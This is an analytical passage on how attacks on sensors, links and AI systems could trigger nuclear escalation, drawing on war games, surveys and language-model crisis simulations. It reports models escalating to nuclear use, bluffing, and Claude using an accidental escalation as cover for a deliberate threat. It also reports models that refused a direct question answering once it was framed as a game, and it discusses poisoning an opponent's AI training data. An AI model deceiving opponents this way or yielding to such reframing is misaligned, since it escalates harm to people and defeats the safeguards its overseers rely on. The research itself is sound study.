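The idea that a conventional war could damage nuclear forces by accident is older than Acton's work on satellites. The Atlantic Council (2021) lists Barry Posen's *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991) among the most important studies on the subject. Posen examined how NATO planned to fight the Soviet Union. To use their aircraft, NATO's air forces would have had to destroy Soviet air defences and radars, and the US Navy intended to hunt submarines in northern waters where the Soviet Union kept many of its nuclear missiles. Each operation made sense in a conventional war, but together they could have persuaded Soviet leaders that NATO was dismantling their ability to retaliate.

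*Would China Go Nuclear?* (Talmadge, 2017) concludes that an American campaign against China could have the same effect, giving Chinese leaders reason to consider limited nuclear use if the war was going badly for them. Their reaction would depend on both the physical damage and their beliefs about American aims. They could accept the loss of a missile base as part of the fight if they thought the United States wanted only to defend Taiwan, but would probably see it as preparation for something worse if they thought the United States wanted to overthrow them.

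Posen and Talmadge were mainly concerned with nuclear forces close to the fighting, which a cautious attacker could try to avoid hitting. The satellites Acton discusses are harder to avoid attacking, because one satellite can serve every battlefield on a continent.

Chinese experts share some of these fears. China Brief's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons* describes a *PLA Daily* article warning that drone swarms could get through air defences and destroy China's means of retaliation, including its command and warning systems. Other Chinese writers reply that drones carry too little explosive to break open a missile silo and too little fuel to search remote mountains and oceans. But radars and antennas are much easier to destroy than silos, so this reply does little to show that warning systems would survive.

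### Ukraine's strikes on Russian warning radars

In May 2024, during a conventional war, Ukraine attacked part of Russia's nuclear early-warning system. On the night of 22 May its drones hit a station at Armavir, in southern Russia, that has two Voronezh-DM radars. These can detect missiles about 6,000 km away, according to RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster. Satellite images showed damage to at least one radar. A few days later Ukraine attacked another station, at Orsk, near Kazakhstan and about 1,500 km from Ukrainian-held territory. Images of that site showed signs of fire but no damage to the radar, according to *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars* (Liang, 2024).

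A Ukrainian intelligence source told Reuters that both stations monitored Ukrainian forces. Acton's calculations support this only in part. The Armavir radar could detect ballistic missiles only over Crimea and a narrow strip of southern Ukraine, because of the Earth's curvature and the direction the radar faces. The Orsk radar faces Kazakhstan and could contribute nothing useful to the war. An American official told *The Washington Post* that neither site had supported Russia's war. At most, therefore, Armavir served both nuclear and conventional forces, and its conventional role was small.

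Washington officially told Kyiv that it was concerned, but it did not become more cautious about the war as a whole. Soon afterwards it let Ukraine use American weapons against Russian units attacking from across the border. Moscow said little. Dmitry Rogozin, a senator and former deputy prime minister, acknowledged the strikes on 25 May and speculated that the United States had known about or even directed them. On 3 June the deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, warned of an "asymmetrical response" and accused the Americans of irresponsibly failing to stop Ukraine.

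In *The United States Should Not Further Loosen Its Prohibition*, Acton (2024) had worried that if Russia believed Washington had ordered the strikes, it might see them as preparation for an American nuclear attack. But Acton thought Russia was unlikely to use nuclear weapons, because doing so would be far out of proportion to the damage. Acton found it more plausible that Russia would put its nuclear forces on higher alert to frighten Ukraine out of further attacks.

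No nuclear escalation followed, most likely because Russia had lost very little warning capability. It had about ten such stations as well as warning satellites, and the damaged radar faced south, while American land-based missiles would come over the Arctic. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so it could not have been preparing a nuclear strike. Acton suggests that Russia's leaders may also have wanted to avoid drawing attention to an embarrassing failure of their air defences. The leaders have not explained their decision, so these reasons are inferences.

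The case is good evidence that a government can lose part of its nuclear warning without panicking. It is much weaker evidence about a war between Russia and the United States, in which the attacker could follow up with nuclear missiles and Russia might lose several radars and satellites within an hour. Iran's 2026 strike on the early-warning radar in Qatar has the same limitation. The United States uses radars of that type to watch for nuclear missiles, but Iran did not have any.

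### What nuclear powers threaten in response

In 2018 the Pentagon listed the non-nuclear attacks that might lead the United States to consider using nuclear weapons. NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks, points out that the list was new in including attacks on nuclear forces, "their command and control, or warning and attack assessment capabilities". Acton objected at the time that the threat was not credible, because disabling a satellite would probably kill nobody, while a nuclear response could start a war that killed tens of millions. China or Russia might attack anyway, and a president would then have to back down or carry out a disastrous threat.

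The Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), the published policy that followed, omits the list. It says that nuclear weapons help to deter "a narrow range of other high consequence, strategic-level attacks", but does not name any. Officials preparing a new strategy confirmed in August 2026 that this part of American policy would stay the same, according to Arms Control Today's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026). An opponent therefore cannot know whether disabling one warning satellite would count. That uncertainty may discourage a careful planner, but it also makes the threshold unclear to anyone trying not to cross it.

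Russian policy is more explicit. The version in force in May 2024 allowed nuclear use after an "attack by adversary against critical governmental or military sites" if losing them would undermine nuclear retaliation. This translation comes from the Australian Citizens Party's *Nuclear war danger escalates*, a partisan article that is otherwise unreliable about the strikes. Russia kept this condition when it revised the policy in November 2024. It also said it would treat aggression by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear power's support as a joint attack, which fits its view of Ukraine. Still, damage to one of about ten stations would not undermine Russia's retaliation, so the strikes on Armavir and Orsk arguably did not meet the condition. Acton advises taking the Russian threat "seriously rather than literally".

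China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. If it keeps that promise, even a crippling conventional attack on its warning system would not bring a nuclear response. But the Pentagon believes that China is building satellites and radars that would let it launch on warning. Acton thinks China would be more likely to adopt such a posture during a crisis than day to day. If so, an attack on the new sensors during a crisis would come when China was relying on them most.

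A government interprets such an attack partly in light of the attacker's war plans. American planners have long aimed at damage limitation, which means destroying or disabling an enemy's nuclear weapons before it can use them. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) explains that the methods include electronic or cyber attacks as well as missiles. A Chinese officer whose warning network fails therefore has good reason to suspect that the United States is trying to destroy or disable China's nuclear weapons. The association, which campaigns for arms control, argues in *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) that such plans encourage Russia and China to launch early in a crisis.

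NBC News reported in August 2026 that the new strategy would give damage limitation less weight. If China and Russia believed this, attacks on shared satellites would frighten them less. But the strategy would also add options for limited nuclear war, which might worry them more about other American moves.

### Fast wars and the temptation to launch early

A fast conventional war could affect nuclear forces even if nobody attacks NC3, as Horowitz (2026) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. A government that expects AI to speed up the fighting may fear losing so quickly that its leaders will be dead or cut off before they can decide about nuclear weapons. It might then plan to launch on warning, or to pre-delegate, which means authorising lower commanders or machines in advance to act. Either would protect it against a surprise attack that destroys its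 leadership, but would make a false alarm more dangerous.

The Soviet Union built a system like this, called Perimeter. Most accounts suggest that if it detected a nuclear attack and the general staff did not respond, it would pass launch authority to local commanders. Historians disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully in service. It seems to have been designed to let Soviet leaders wait before ordering a launch, knowing that retaliation would follow even if they died. But a system that treats silence as a sign of destruction could register the leaders as dead when only their communication links had failed. An enemy who cut those links for conventional military reasons would therefore remove one of the safeguards.

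Horowitz doubts that most governments would go far in this direction. Leaders dislike giving up control over nuclear weapons, and their war plans already allow for losing a conventional war quickly. Armed forces also have good reason to distrust AI for nuclear warning. Engineers would have to train it on simulated attacks, because nobody has a large set of real ones, and it might fail on a real attack that looked different.

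Horowitz thinks a government's confidence in its second-strike capability matters most. A country with submarines hidden at sea can wait out an ambiguous warning, because it can still retaliate the next day. The Pentagon similarly wrote in 2022 that American forces could survive an initial attack and did not depend on launching under attack. Horowitz expects North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to find automation more tempting. He thinks Russia's interest in nuclear-armed drones may come from its conventional weakness against the United States.

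The governments most likely to launch on a doubtful warning are also easier to blind because they have fewer sensors, while those that can best afford backup satellites have the least to fear from blinding.

Confidence can also change during a war. A country that trusts its submarines in peacetime may trust them less after it loses contact with two, whether an enemy has sunk them or only jammed the link. Horowitz accepts that shared command systems complicate the reassuring side of the argument, because a purely conventional war could then put nuclear forces at risk.

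Horowitz expects people to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little after it disappoints them, and finally about as much as it deserves. The early period would be the most dangerous, when an officer might accept the software's false warning without checking it. Once trust had fallen, an officer might ignore software that had correctly identified a false alarm. This is still a theory, and Horowitz admits that there is hardly any evidence yet about AI in nuclear forces.

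Johnson puts more weight on how machines can make frightened leaders more frightened, as the Soviet warning program VRYAN did. The two views fit together fairly well, because the Kremlin turned to VRYAN when it doubted it could survive an American first strike, as Horowitz's theory predicts. In a June 2025 paper for SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer look beyond NC3 to the effects of military AI more generally. That wider view matters because a government that keeps AI out of its nuclear command can still face a nuclear crisis caused by AI-enabled conventional forces.

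### When blinding makes both sides safer

Much of the fear about AI and nuclear war is that sensors and software could find all of a country's mobile launchers and submarines. A rival could then hope to destroy them in one strike, so the country would have reason to use them first. But Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI can also help a country hide its forces and deceive an opponent's AI, so the technology may leave attackers less certain of success.

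Even a modest loss of accuracy can protect an arsenal. Suppose a country has 20 mobile launchers, and an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the attacker has a 0.9²⁰, or 12 per cent, chance of destroying them all. If decoys and false signals lower the chance for each launcher to 60 per cent, the chance of destroying them all falls to about 1 in 27,000, and on average 8 launchers survive. The calculation fails if a single breach reveals every launcher's location, for example if the attacker breaks into the network used to direct the launchers.

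Kallenborn (2019), in *AI Risks to Nuclear Deterrence Are Real*, is more worried that an attack could succeed but recommends similar defences. AI would need to work well only briefly to give an attacker what Kallenborn calls a window of opportunity. Neither side would know whether the window was open, and a country that moved its bombers to protect them might seem to be preparing an attack. Kallenborn suggests corrupting the data on which an opponent trains its software, broadcasting false submarine sounds, and building underwater drones that imitate nuclear submarines.

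Horowitz thinks the attacker's task is hard even without such tricks, because a launcher located at noon may have moved by the time a missile arrives at half past. To strike first, a country would have to track every launcher at once and keep sending updated positions to its weapons in flight.

Blinding sensors tends to protect deterrence if they are used to find retaliatory forces, and to threaten it if they are used to detect incoming missiles. Some sensors do both. A satellite that photographs missile bases can guide an attack on them, but it can also show that the launchers are still in their garages. If China dazzled American imaging satellites to protect its launchers, it would have less reason to fear a first strike. But the Americans would lose sight of the launchers during a crisis and might think that China was about to fire them.

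Decoys seem a much safer way to get the protection that Geist describes than poisoning data, as Kallenborn proposes. A country that hides its launchers among decoys on its own territory does not interfere with its opponent's warning system. But if it corrupts the opponent's training data, it cannot be sure which systems the damage will reach, because the same data might later train software that watches for missile launches.

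### A nuclear explosion as a weapon against computers

Some specialists have considered the far more drastic option of disabling the electronics of an opponent's military AI with a nuclear explosion high above the Earth. Gamma rays from the explosion knock electrons loose in the upper atmosphere. The Earth's magnetic field bends the electrons' paths, and together they emit an extremely strong burst of radio waves. This burst, the first part of what is called an electromagnetic pulse, lasts less than a millionth of a second and can destroy unprotected electronics, especially if connected to antennas or long wires. A slower part of the pulse drives currents through power lines and can damage the transformers that data centres rely on.

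People on the ground would feel no blast, which may make the idea sound like a cleaner kind of war. But the pulse reaches everything in line of sight of the explosion. For an explosion at height *h* above an Earth of radius *R*, the affected area extends along the ground for

R × arccos[R / (R + h)],

with the angle in radians. At a height of 100 km this comes to about 1,120 km in every direction. A pulse from that height above Taiwan would reach Shanghai, Hong Kong, Manila and the American bases on Okinawa. At 40 km it would still extend about 710 km. The strength varies within the area, but an attacker could not spare one country and disable its neighbour.

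In July 1962, the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton nuclear weapon 400 km above the Pacific in a test called Starfish Prime. The electromagnetic pulse put out street lights in Hawaii, about 1,450 km away. Electrons from the explosion stayed trapped in the Earth's magnetic field and disabled several satellites over the following months. Thousands of commercial satellites now fly in low orbits, and a similar explosion would endanger every country's satellites there, including the attacker's.

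The damage to military AI is much less predictable. The tests of 1962 came before modern microchips, and the following year a treaty banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere and in space. Armed forces shield some of their most important equipment against a pulse, while hospitals and power companies mostly do not. An attacker might black out several cities and leave the military computers running. Computers in another part of the world would also escape damage.

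An attacker could not easily explain its intentions either. A missile or satellite would have to carry the weapon, and a warning system that detects a missile cannot show whether its warhead will explode in space or over a capital. Military planners have long expected a large nuclear attack to begin with a pulse that disables command links, so the victim may prepare for the rest of such an attack. The pulse could also damage the radars and radios the victim would need to confirm that no other weapons were coming.

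The Pentagon wrote in 2022 that any nuclear use, "regardless of location or yield", would fundamentally change a conflict and could lead to uncontrolled escalation. That includes exploding a nuclear weapon in space. Attacks on a shared satellite or radar are dangerous because the victim may wrongly think that a nuclear war has begun, but if the damage came from the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion, the victim would be right.

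## Which attacks cross a threshold: war games and experiments

No government has yet had to respond to a nuclear-armed rival that has blinded or paralysed its forces, so researchers put people in imaginary crises to learn how one might react. In a war game, players take the roles of leaders or commanders and often spend hours working out what to do. In a survey experiment, many people read slightly different versions of a story and choose a response, so researchers can see whether changing one detail changes the answers. According to the European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025), the 1983 American war game Proud Prophet ended in a simulated nuclear exchange and helped turn Washington away from the idea that it could control nuclear escalation.

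### Damage or the kind of weapon

Strategists disagree about what makes a victim retaliate severely. On the effects-based view, a government responds to the damage and deaths an attack causes, whatever weapon the attacker used. On the means-based view, a government sees cyber, conventional and nuclear attacks as different in kind, so a cyber attack that blacks out a city provokes a milder response than a bombing that does the same. Farrell and Glaser (2018) describe American cyber strategy as largely effects-based, but note that some influential analysts worry that answering a cyber attack with bombs would be a dangerous escalation.

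Telling the two views apart requires an experiment that keeps the damage the same and changes the weapon. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider did this in survey experiments with the American public, published in 2019 as *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains*. A firebreak here is a gap between kinds of weapon that people hesitate to cross. Respondents were less willing to retaliate with force against a cyber attack than against other attacks, even when the damage was comparable. Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, suggests that cyber attacks may provoke weaker emotions than more visible uses of power.

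The respondents were private citizens, with no advisers to consult and no enemy who could respond to their choice. Inkstick Media's *Ladder Theory* reports that the American public's response to a cyber attack also depends on how much harm the attack does and who launched it. These findings are compatible, since people may want a stronger response to a worse cyber attack but still a milder one than they would want if a missile had done the same damage.

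In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), Erik Lin-Greenberg used war games to test how national security professionals would respond after an opponent shot down either a large drone or an aircraft with a crew. Those who had lost a drone escalated less. This result fits both views, because the loss of a drone kills nobody. It is also a rough guide to how a government might react to losing an unmanned satellite. But an army that loses a vital satellite may not be able to carry on as it would after losing one drone.

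The predicted response to an attack on sensors, links or computers therefore depends heavily on what counts as an effect. Dazzling a satellite kills nobody and may damage nothing, so both views predict a mild response if only deaths and damage count. If lost military power also counts, the effects-based view predicts a severe response whenever the satellite is important enough.

Schneider reviews statistical studies of many real cyber operations, along with games and surveys, and finds that cyber operations are not associated with more violent crises and sometimes calm them. But most of the real operations took place in calmer times, and *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* gives reason to expect worse in an acute crisis. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* notes that nobody has yet seen cyber operations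 in a military crisis between two nuclear-armed equals.

### A weakness in nuclear command

The largest set of games on this subject, reported in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023), put 580 players in such a crisis. They took part in 115 teams, in places including the US Naval War College, Norway, Thailand and Argentina. Each team of four to six played the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state. An equally strong neighbour had stirred up an uprising in a disputed border region and sent in security forces. In a second, more intense crisis, the neighbour invaded and considered using nuclear weapons first.

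The organisers randomly varied whether a team had a cyber weapon that would probably stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown time, and whether the team learned that the neighbour had the same weapon to use against it. This produced four groups.

| Who has the cyber weapon | Teams that put nuclear forces on alert in the first crisis | Teams that used nuclear weapons in the second crisis |
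|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 28% | 0% |
| Only the neighbour | 28% | 0% |
| Both sides | 38% | 11% |
| Only the team | 41% | 21% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first crisis, and only 9 per cent did in the second. If the groups were of equal size, that means about nine teams, all of which had the cyber weapon. If the weapon made no difference, the chance that all nine would have it would be 0.5⁹, or about 1 in 500.

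These results support only part of the argument that vulnerability rewards striking first. According to the formula for striking first, an attack should be more tempting when a side can disable its enemy (a higher F) and when it fears being disabled (a lower S). In the games, the ability to disable the neighbour made teams more aggressive, but fear of being disabled did not. Many players in the vulnerable teams said the weakness made them more cautious about nuclear weapons. Some doubted that their own weapons would launch, which lowers F as well as S.

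Players trusted the cyber weapon more than its description justified. The organisers had described the weapon and the weakness in nearly identical terms, including the uncertainty about how long the effect would last. Yet in the second crisis, 82 per cent of teams used the weapon when only they had it, and 92 per cent used it when the neighbour had it too. About 30 per cent of the teams without the weapon still planned an attack on the neighbour's nuclear command.

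In the second crisis, 43 teams also wrote plans to disable or destroy the neighbour's nuclear forces. Of these, 20 relied on the cyber weapon, 19 combined it with other attacks such as air strikes, and only 4 planned to attack without it. Players often chose the cyber weapon because they thought it less escalatory than bombing, which fits the means-based view, but choosing it then encouraged some of them to bomb as well.

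Vulnerable teams created a different danger when they tried to protect their ability to retaliate. Several gave lower commanders authority to launch nuclear weapons or planned to automate the launch. One team told its commanders to retaliate for a successful attack on the command system as well as for a nuclear attack, so a cyber attack that killed nobody could have started a nuclear war.

The games left out most of what makes a real attack confusing. Players knew from a handout that the vulnerability existed and what it could do, but nobody exploited it against them, and no opposing team responded to their moves. Schneider and colleagues made the cyber weapon more powerful than most real ones are likely to be, so that nobody could attribute a lack of effect to a weak weapon. Only about 16 per cent of players called themselves nuclear experts. The results are therefore good evidence of how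 a mixed group reasons about a known vulnerability, but weaker evidence of how officials would reason just after losing contact with their forces.

### Handing decisions to weapons

In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues describe a RAND war game in which players fought a conflict in East Asia with AI-enabled forces and could choose how much autonomy to give their weapons. Some players gave their weapons more autonomy to signal resolve. The speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation.

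One exploratory game cannot show how often this would happen. But it suggests a danger that a survey question would miss, because the setting players choose as a signal also determines what the weapon does next. Players who want to look determined may give up the chance to change their minds, like the teams that pre-delegated nuclear launch.

### What NATO's experts expected

The Atlantic Council and NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist produced the study that deals most directly with attacks on military AI. For it, Kunertova reviewed published material and interviewed experts, then tested the findings at an off-the-record workshop in Washington. The participants, who were policy experts and scholars, considered both autonomous weapons and decision-support systems. The last stage of the study set out possible futures for NATO.

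The experts thought an opponent would most probably do four things:

- blind the sensors that supply new data
- spread misinformation that fits no pattern the algorithms know
- damage undersea cables
- spy on suppliers' laboratories

Bombing data centres is not on this list, which fits the experts' ranking of people as the most vulnerable part of military AI and computing as the least. The study came out in March 2026, the same month Iran first hit Amazon's data centres. The experts seem to have underestimated the appeal of such targets, but they may still have been right about vulnerability, because no army is known to have lost much of its AI in the strikes.

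The workshop also tested how NATO might respond to an enemy's use of AI, in a scenario where a mass of fast, AI-enabled drones attacked the Baltic region. Participants preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare, often together, followed by conventional strikes, cyber attacks and directed-energy weapons, such as lasers and microwave beams. They thought economic sanctions were too slow to help immediately. A nuclear weapon designed for its electromagnetic pulse was the least likely response and the most escalatory, and participants agreed that using one over NATO territory would be unacceptable.

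This order fits the means-based view only partly. Electronic warfare came well before conventional strikes, as that view predicts. But cyber attacks were in the same group as the strikes, although players in the nuclear command games thought them milder. The ranking may also combine how little a response provokes an enemy with how well it stops the enemy's drones, and the same response is not always best at both.

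In the discussion, participants saw enemy troops nearby as more escalatory than a swarm of AI-powered drones, which supported Kunertova's conclusion that AI does not by itself lower the nuclear threshold. In an earlier experimental game by Andrew Reddie and Bethany Goldblum, having low-yield nuclear weapons available also did not seem to make nuclear use more likely. Players used them instead of larger nuclear weapons.

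However, the Baltic scenario had NATO facing an enemy's AI, not losing its own. Kunertova warns that if a unit cannot operate without its AI, a successful attack on that AI may warrant a response "more escalatory than tit-for-tat cyber exchanges". Governments may therefore care much more about losing AI that their own forces need than about whether the drone that hits them uses AI.

In the most plausible of the study's three main futures, AI changes how armies fight without making rivals feel more threatened. In the most dangerous, AI gives a real advantage and rivals respond with new weapons, including nuclear ones meant to destroy electronics. In the third, governments believe exaggerated claims about AI and mistake military exercises for preparations to attack, which could happen without any great advance in technology. Players' confidence in an untested cyber weapon makes this third future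 easier to believe.

Kunertova does not say how many people took part in the workshop. The participants ranked responses to only one attack, so the workshop could not show what they would have done if diplomacy had failed and the drones had kept coming.

### Language models as players

Since 2024, researchers have also run crisis games with large language models in place of people. They can run hundreds of these games in the time a human team needs for one, and the models' output includes reasons for their moves.

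Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published an early and influential experiment in 2024. As Elbaum and Panter (2025) describe it in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, eight copies of a model each led an imaginary country for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. The game began with an invasion, a cyber attack or no crisis at all. All five models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly. The worst was a version of GPT-4 that had skipped the training stage in which people rate a model's answers. Those models are now far out of date, so the experiment is mainly of historical interest.

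*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models directly with people in a war game about a naval crisis between the United States and China in 2026. National security experts had to advise the president on how to limit damage to an aircraft carrier group without escalating, and set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The organisers varied how accurate the weapon was and how well its crew had trained. In Payne's summary of the comparison (*AI Arms and Influence*, 2026), the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and small changes in the scenario affected them strongly.

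Payne then ran a more elaborate tournament of 21 games, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's move. It then announced what it would do and separately chose its actual action, which allowed it to bluff. Occasionally the program replaced the chosen action with a more violent one, and only the model whose action had been replaced was told that this was an accident.

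At least one side made nuclear threats in every game. Claude reached the level of tactical nuclear use, meaning nuclear weapons on the battlefield, in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war was rarer. Gemini chose it once, and accidents pushed GPT-5.2 into it twice. Nuclear moves, including threats, led the opponent to de-escalate only 25 per cent of the time. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the menu, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender.

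GPT-5.2 escalated to tactical nuclear use in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. The deadline was the turn on which the losing side's defeat became final, so it gave the model a reason to gamble but no less time to think. The result therefore does not show that short decision times cause escalation. The games with deadlines also had different scenarios from those without, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

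The accidents more closely resemble the problem of working out why a sensor has gone silent. They happened in 86 per cent of games, and the opponent saw only a sudden escalation, with no sign that it was unintended. Some models tried to exploit their own accidents. Claude, for example, reasoned that its accident could provide cover for a deliberate nuclear threat, because the opponent might read both as parts of one plan.

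### How much the instructions matter

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, put models in charge of two nuclear powers with a long-running border dispute. They expected similar escalation, but the models avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. The models began to use nuclear weapons after the analysts gave that side the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms.

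This suggests that the goal may matter more than the model. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their game also differed from Payne's in letting players write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. They acknowledge that they cannot tell which difference kept their early games peaceful.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suspect the training data instead. The best-known books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to accept defeat or end a war. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, while officials express their doubts in private. A model trained on public documents would therefore learn from the threats without seeing the doubts.

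Elbaum and Panter tested simple ways to make a model less aggressive in a version of Rivera's game that began without a crisis. They used Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and scored each country's actions from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear attack.

One method was to lower the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its choices are. A language model picks each word using the same softmax formula as an image-recognition network, but first divides every score by the temperature. If "attack" has a score of 1 and "negotiate" a score of 2, the model picks "attack" 27 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, 12 per cent at 0.5, and almost never at 0.01. In the experiment, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.01 cut the average escalation score by 48 per cent.

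Lowering the temperature makes an attack less likely only if the model gives its highest score to a mild option. If "attack" had the highest score, lowering the temperature would make an attack almost certain.

The other method was to add a short instruction. Asking the model to write private thoughts about how to de-escalate before it acted cut the average score by 57 per cent. It also eliminated nuclear attacks, which had occurred about six times across the ten original simulations. Giving the model a summary of research on escalation cut the score by only 8 per cent.

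Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results are encouraging, but they come from one small model, and the experiment did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims. A country that avoided escalation by giving up whatever its rival demanded would score well. If a sentence about de-escalation can make a model escalate less, one about winning can make it escalate more, as may have happened at Livermore.

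### What a model's play can show

A model's play is good evidence of how that model responds to that game, which is useful if a government plans to ask the model for advice or suspects that its enemy does. The model's play cannot show how a president would act, because a model has no country to lose and no colleagues who can overrule it. By contrast, a player in one of the nuclear command games complained of being "overruled and impeached" for wanting to use nuclear weapons.

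Running a model many times does not correct its bias, because every run repeats it. League and Dawson compare this to weighing a steak again and again with the butcher's thumb on the scale. In their Napoleonic games, the model playing France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game, apparently reproducing history rather than responding to the situation.

The wording of a question can change whether a model responds to it. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a test of nine models on the same nuclear decision in different languages. Several refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the researchers presented the decision as a move in an academic game. A government that tested its model with only the direct question might overestimate the model's safety.

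Models may be more useful as opponents for human players. In November 2025, an AI system played Russia in an Arctic crisis against defence attachés from NATO countries. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) reports that the system applied realistic pressure through ambiguous and deniable moves. But it was poor at imitating leaders' personalities and the friction between institutions, which might decide whether a real government escalates.

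### What nobody has tested

Across the human studies, people were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even when a rival was invading or could disable their own. The language models used them far more readily, which is a good reason not to treat a model as a substitute for a cabinet. The human studies also suggest that attacks without casualties usually provoke less retaliation, although the NATO experts treated cyber attacks as more serious than jamming.

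These studies give less support to the idea that a frightened government will strike before it loses its systems. In the nuclear command games, overconfidence in a new weapon did more harm than fear. Delegation was the other main danger in those games and in RAND's, because players authorized commanders or machines to act before knowing what events they would be responding to.

None of these studies tested the simultaneous loss of sensing, links and computing, and the comparison shows how far each was from doing so.

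| Study | Who made the decisions | What they faced |
|---|---|---|
| Kreps and Schneider | Members of the American public | Attacks with different weapons and comparable damage |
| Lin-Greenberg | National security professionals | The loss of a drone or a crewed aircraft |
| Wong and colleagues | Players at RAND's game | Fast autonomous weapons |
| Schneider and colleagues | 580 people of mixed background | A known weakness in nuclear command |
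| Kunertova | Invited experts | An enemy's AI-enabled drones |
| Payne | Language models | Nuclear crises with deadlines and accidents |

In all of these games, the players could still read and trust the description of the crisis. Yet Schneider argues that the most dangerous cyber attacks exploit people's trust in data to spoil their decisions. A team that reads on a handout that its command system has a flaw knows what the problem is, unlike a team whose map is false.

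Schneider also argues that the danger depends on the network's shape. A few large hubs make a deliberate first strike more attractive, while many small, interconnected parts are harder to disable but can cause accidents through their complexity. AI-enabled forces combine these features, because they collect data from many sensors and merge it in a few processing centres. None of the published games described here varied the network's shape.

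One obstacle to a better experiment is the number of players it would need. Testing the loss of sensing, links and computing separately and in every combination would take eight groups of teams, including one that loses nothing. The nuclear command games had four groups, which took 580 players and two years. Eight groups of the same size would need 1,160 players. Organisers could start with two groups, one that loses all three and one that loses nothing, which would take about 290 players. That would show whether the combined loss makes people escalate, but not which part of it matters most. The organisers would also have to hide the cause of the failure from the players, because working it out is the hardest part of the decision.

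## What could lower the risk

An army that can keep fighting without its AI gives an enemy less reason to attack that AI, and has less reason to strike first for fear of losing it. Spare equipment and practice at fighting without AI can therefore make a crisis safer even if the two governments never talk. Governments can also change who may give orders when time is short, or agree with rivals to leave some targets alone. All these measures have drawbacks, and some undermine others.

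### Spare sensors and links

In the earlier example, each of two fragile armies had reason to strike first once it thought an attack more than 22 per cent likely. Suppose one of them buys backups, so that being struck first is worth 40 to it instead of 10, and striking it first is worth 60 to its enemy instead of 80. The thresholds become

(100 − 80) / (100 − 40) = 33 per cent for the buyer, and (100 − 60) / (100 − 10) = 44 per cent for its enemy.

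Once one side has bought a second set of links, both sides need stronger suspicions before they attack, and the purchase restrains the enemy more than the buyer. But it restrains the enemy only if the enemy knows about it, because a general who doesn't will still expect an attack on the first set to succeed.

Backups also have to be independent, so that one attack can't disable them all. Suppose a headquarters has three cables and an attack has a separate 20 per cent chance of cutting each one. The chance of losing all three is 0.8 per cent. If all three also run through one building that the enemy has a 10 per cent chance of destroying, the chance of losing them all rises to about 11 per cent, and a fourth cable through the same building would barely lower it. Kunertova advises NATO to map such dependencies, spread its data centres over more places, and store shielded generators, fuel and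 radios near the front. Balloons or drones could relay messages if the enemy destroys equipment on the ground.

Shielding adds weight and cost to equipment and shortens drones' flight time, so it poorly suits armies that want thousands of cheap drones. Spare radars are even harder to afford. Backup computing has worked better, both for most of Amazon's customers in the Gulf and for Ukraine's government.

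Resilience gives leaders less reason to act in a panic, but it may also lead them to take more risks in a dispute, because they expect their forces to survive retaliation.

### Practice without AI

Backup links are of little use if staff have forgotten how to work with them. Kunertova wants exercises to include broken sensors, ambiguous data and deliberate attempts to deceive the software, so that troops learn to question its output without slowing down too much. In 2015 the US Naval Academy resumed teaching officers to navigate by the stars, about a decade after dropping the subject, partly because of worries about cyber attacks on satellite navigation.

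A sextant can replace a satellite receiver fairly well, but a small staff cannot do all of Maven's work by hand. A realistic exercise would therefore teach the staff which tasks to skip when the software is unavailable. If a headquarters can check 300 targets a day with the software and 30 without it, someone has to decide beforehand which 30 matter most.

Such exercises take time away from other training. A rival that sees units switching off their networks might also suspect preparations for war, so announcing large exercises in advance would help. Kunertova reports no trial of how much such practice improves performance. The results from the West Point cadets are encouraging but indirect evidence.

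### Software that reports its own faults

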